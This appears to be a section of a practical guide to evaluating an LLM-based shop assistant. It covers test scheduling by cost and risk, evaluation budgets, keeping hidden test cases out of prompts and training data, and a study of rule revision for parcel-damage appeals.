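For running the tests, hamel.dev weighs the cost of each one against how often it still finds failures and how much those failures would hurt the business. Its examples include these:

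| Test | Recent results | Harm from a failure | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive judge of answer quality | All pass | Medium | Every two weeks, or retire |
| Code that checks a saved contact | All pass | Medium | Every change |
| Expensive judge of a new refund policy | None pass | Medium | As often as possible |
| Cheaper judge of whether the problem was solved | Some pass | Medium | Nightly |
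| Expensive judge of confidentiality | All pass | High | Before each release |
| Judge of a minor formatting preference | Some pass | Low | Occasionally, replace with code, or retire |

### What upkeep costs and saves

Suppose a run of the shop's assistant costs 5 cents, a judge's verdict costs 3 cents, and code checks are free. The team makes 60 changes a month and runs all 650 cases five times for each change. That is 195,000 runs at 8 cents each, or $15,600 a month, compared with $1,200 for the original 50 cases.

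Now suppose the team merges or deletes 150 cases, switches another 150 to code graders, and runs the rest according to their value.

| Cases | Schedule | Runs a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 capability cases, LLM judge | 5 runs, every change | 30,000 | $2,400 |
| 150 regression cases, code grader | 5 runs, every change | 45,000 | $2,250 |
| 230 regression cases that always pass, LLM judge | 5 runs, twice a month | 2,300 | $184 |
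| 20 cases on severe failures, LLM judge | 20 runs, four releases a month | 1,600 | $128 |
| Total: 500 | | 78,900 | $4,962 |

The bill falls by about two-thirds. Running the cases that always pass less frequently accounts for just over half of the saving. The code graders save the least, because the shop still pays to run the assistant.

The drawback is that a fault can go unnoticed for two weeks, during which the team makes about 30 changes. To find the change that caused it, the team can test the version in the middle, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes about five steps.

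People's time is a separate cost. If someone paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking each case every quarter, the checks cost about $1,440 a month for 650 cases and about $1,110 for 500.

### Keeping tests that always pass

A test that always passes can be worth keeping because a long run of passes is weak evidence that a rare fault won't return. Even after 100 releases without a failure, the chance that the next release brings the fault back could be about 3%.

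A test for a severe failure is justified even if the failure is much less likely. The 20 severe cases cost $32 per release. If a leak of another customer's address costs the shop $8,000 and these cases would catch it, they pay for themselves as long as more than one release in 250 would cause a leak. The shop would need roughly 750 clean releases to be confident that the risk was lower than that.

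The same reasoning could justify a test for any imaginable disaster. To prevent this, hamel.dev advises developers to show that they can trigger an error at least once before building a test for it. The address leak has already happened, so it qualifies for a test.

### Stored failures in prompts and training data

A developer may paste the trainers conversation into the assistant's prompt as an example of a correct refusal, or include it in training data. The assistant may then pass the case because it has seen the answer. The case can stay in the regression set, where it still detects the return of that exact failure, but a pass is no longer good evidence that the assistant can handle similar new requests.

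The same applies to a judge whose prompt contains graded outputs, an idea that excited one participant in the EvalGen study.

A hidden case is fairly easy to keep out of the prompt if few people can open it, but harder to keep out of training data because the original conversation is still in the production logs. Training a model on those logs includes the hidden case, even though nobody copied it from the evaluation set. The team should therefore use the link in each case's record to exclude the original trace and any synthetic variants of it from training.

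The invented order number in each case can serve as a marker, so before a release the team can search its prompts, training files and help pages for the numbers of hidden cases. The search won't find paraphrased cases, so the team should also record whenever it uses a case as an example, and move that case out of the hidden set.

### A parcel carrier's three benchmarks

In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when a large Chinese logistics carrier repeatedly revised a system based on the system's errors. The system decides whether to approve appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. A person revised its rules over 22 days, and the final version applied them as ordinary code, without calling a language model.

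| Benchmark | Cases | Accuracy | Accuracy if it approved everything | Share of rejections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| Held out, from just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| Later week | 894 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |

The accuracies are only weak evidence of a gradual decline, because the margins of error overlap and the benchmarks contain different shares of appeals that deserve approval. The system beat a baseline of approving every appeal by 2.2 points in the later week, compared with 0.7 points on the held-out cases.

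The later week isn't a clean test either, because the developer used errors from that week to write new rules. Between an earlier version and the final one, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on that week but only 0.3 points on the held-out cases. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding each case. For a cleaner test, the developer could freeze the rules, collect another week of appeals, and have auditors decide them without seeing the system's answers.

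In a separate experiment, Zha and colleagues gave five language models the rules as written instructions. Eight rounds of revision raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 78.9% on the 111 cases used for the revisions. On 40 held-out cases, accuracy was 75.1% with the revised rules and 76.4% with the original ones, so the improvement didn't carry over. However, the models' accuracy at assigning each appeal to a category improved by about 16 points on both sets. A team that tested only on the cases used for the revisions would have missed this difference.

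The old cases were still useful for catching a bad change. A practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without first testing it on a fixed benchmark. Average accuracy on the 111 cases fell from 78.9% to 66.8%, a drop large enough to detect before release with even a modest regression set.
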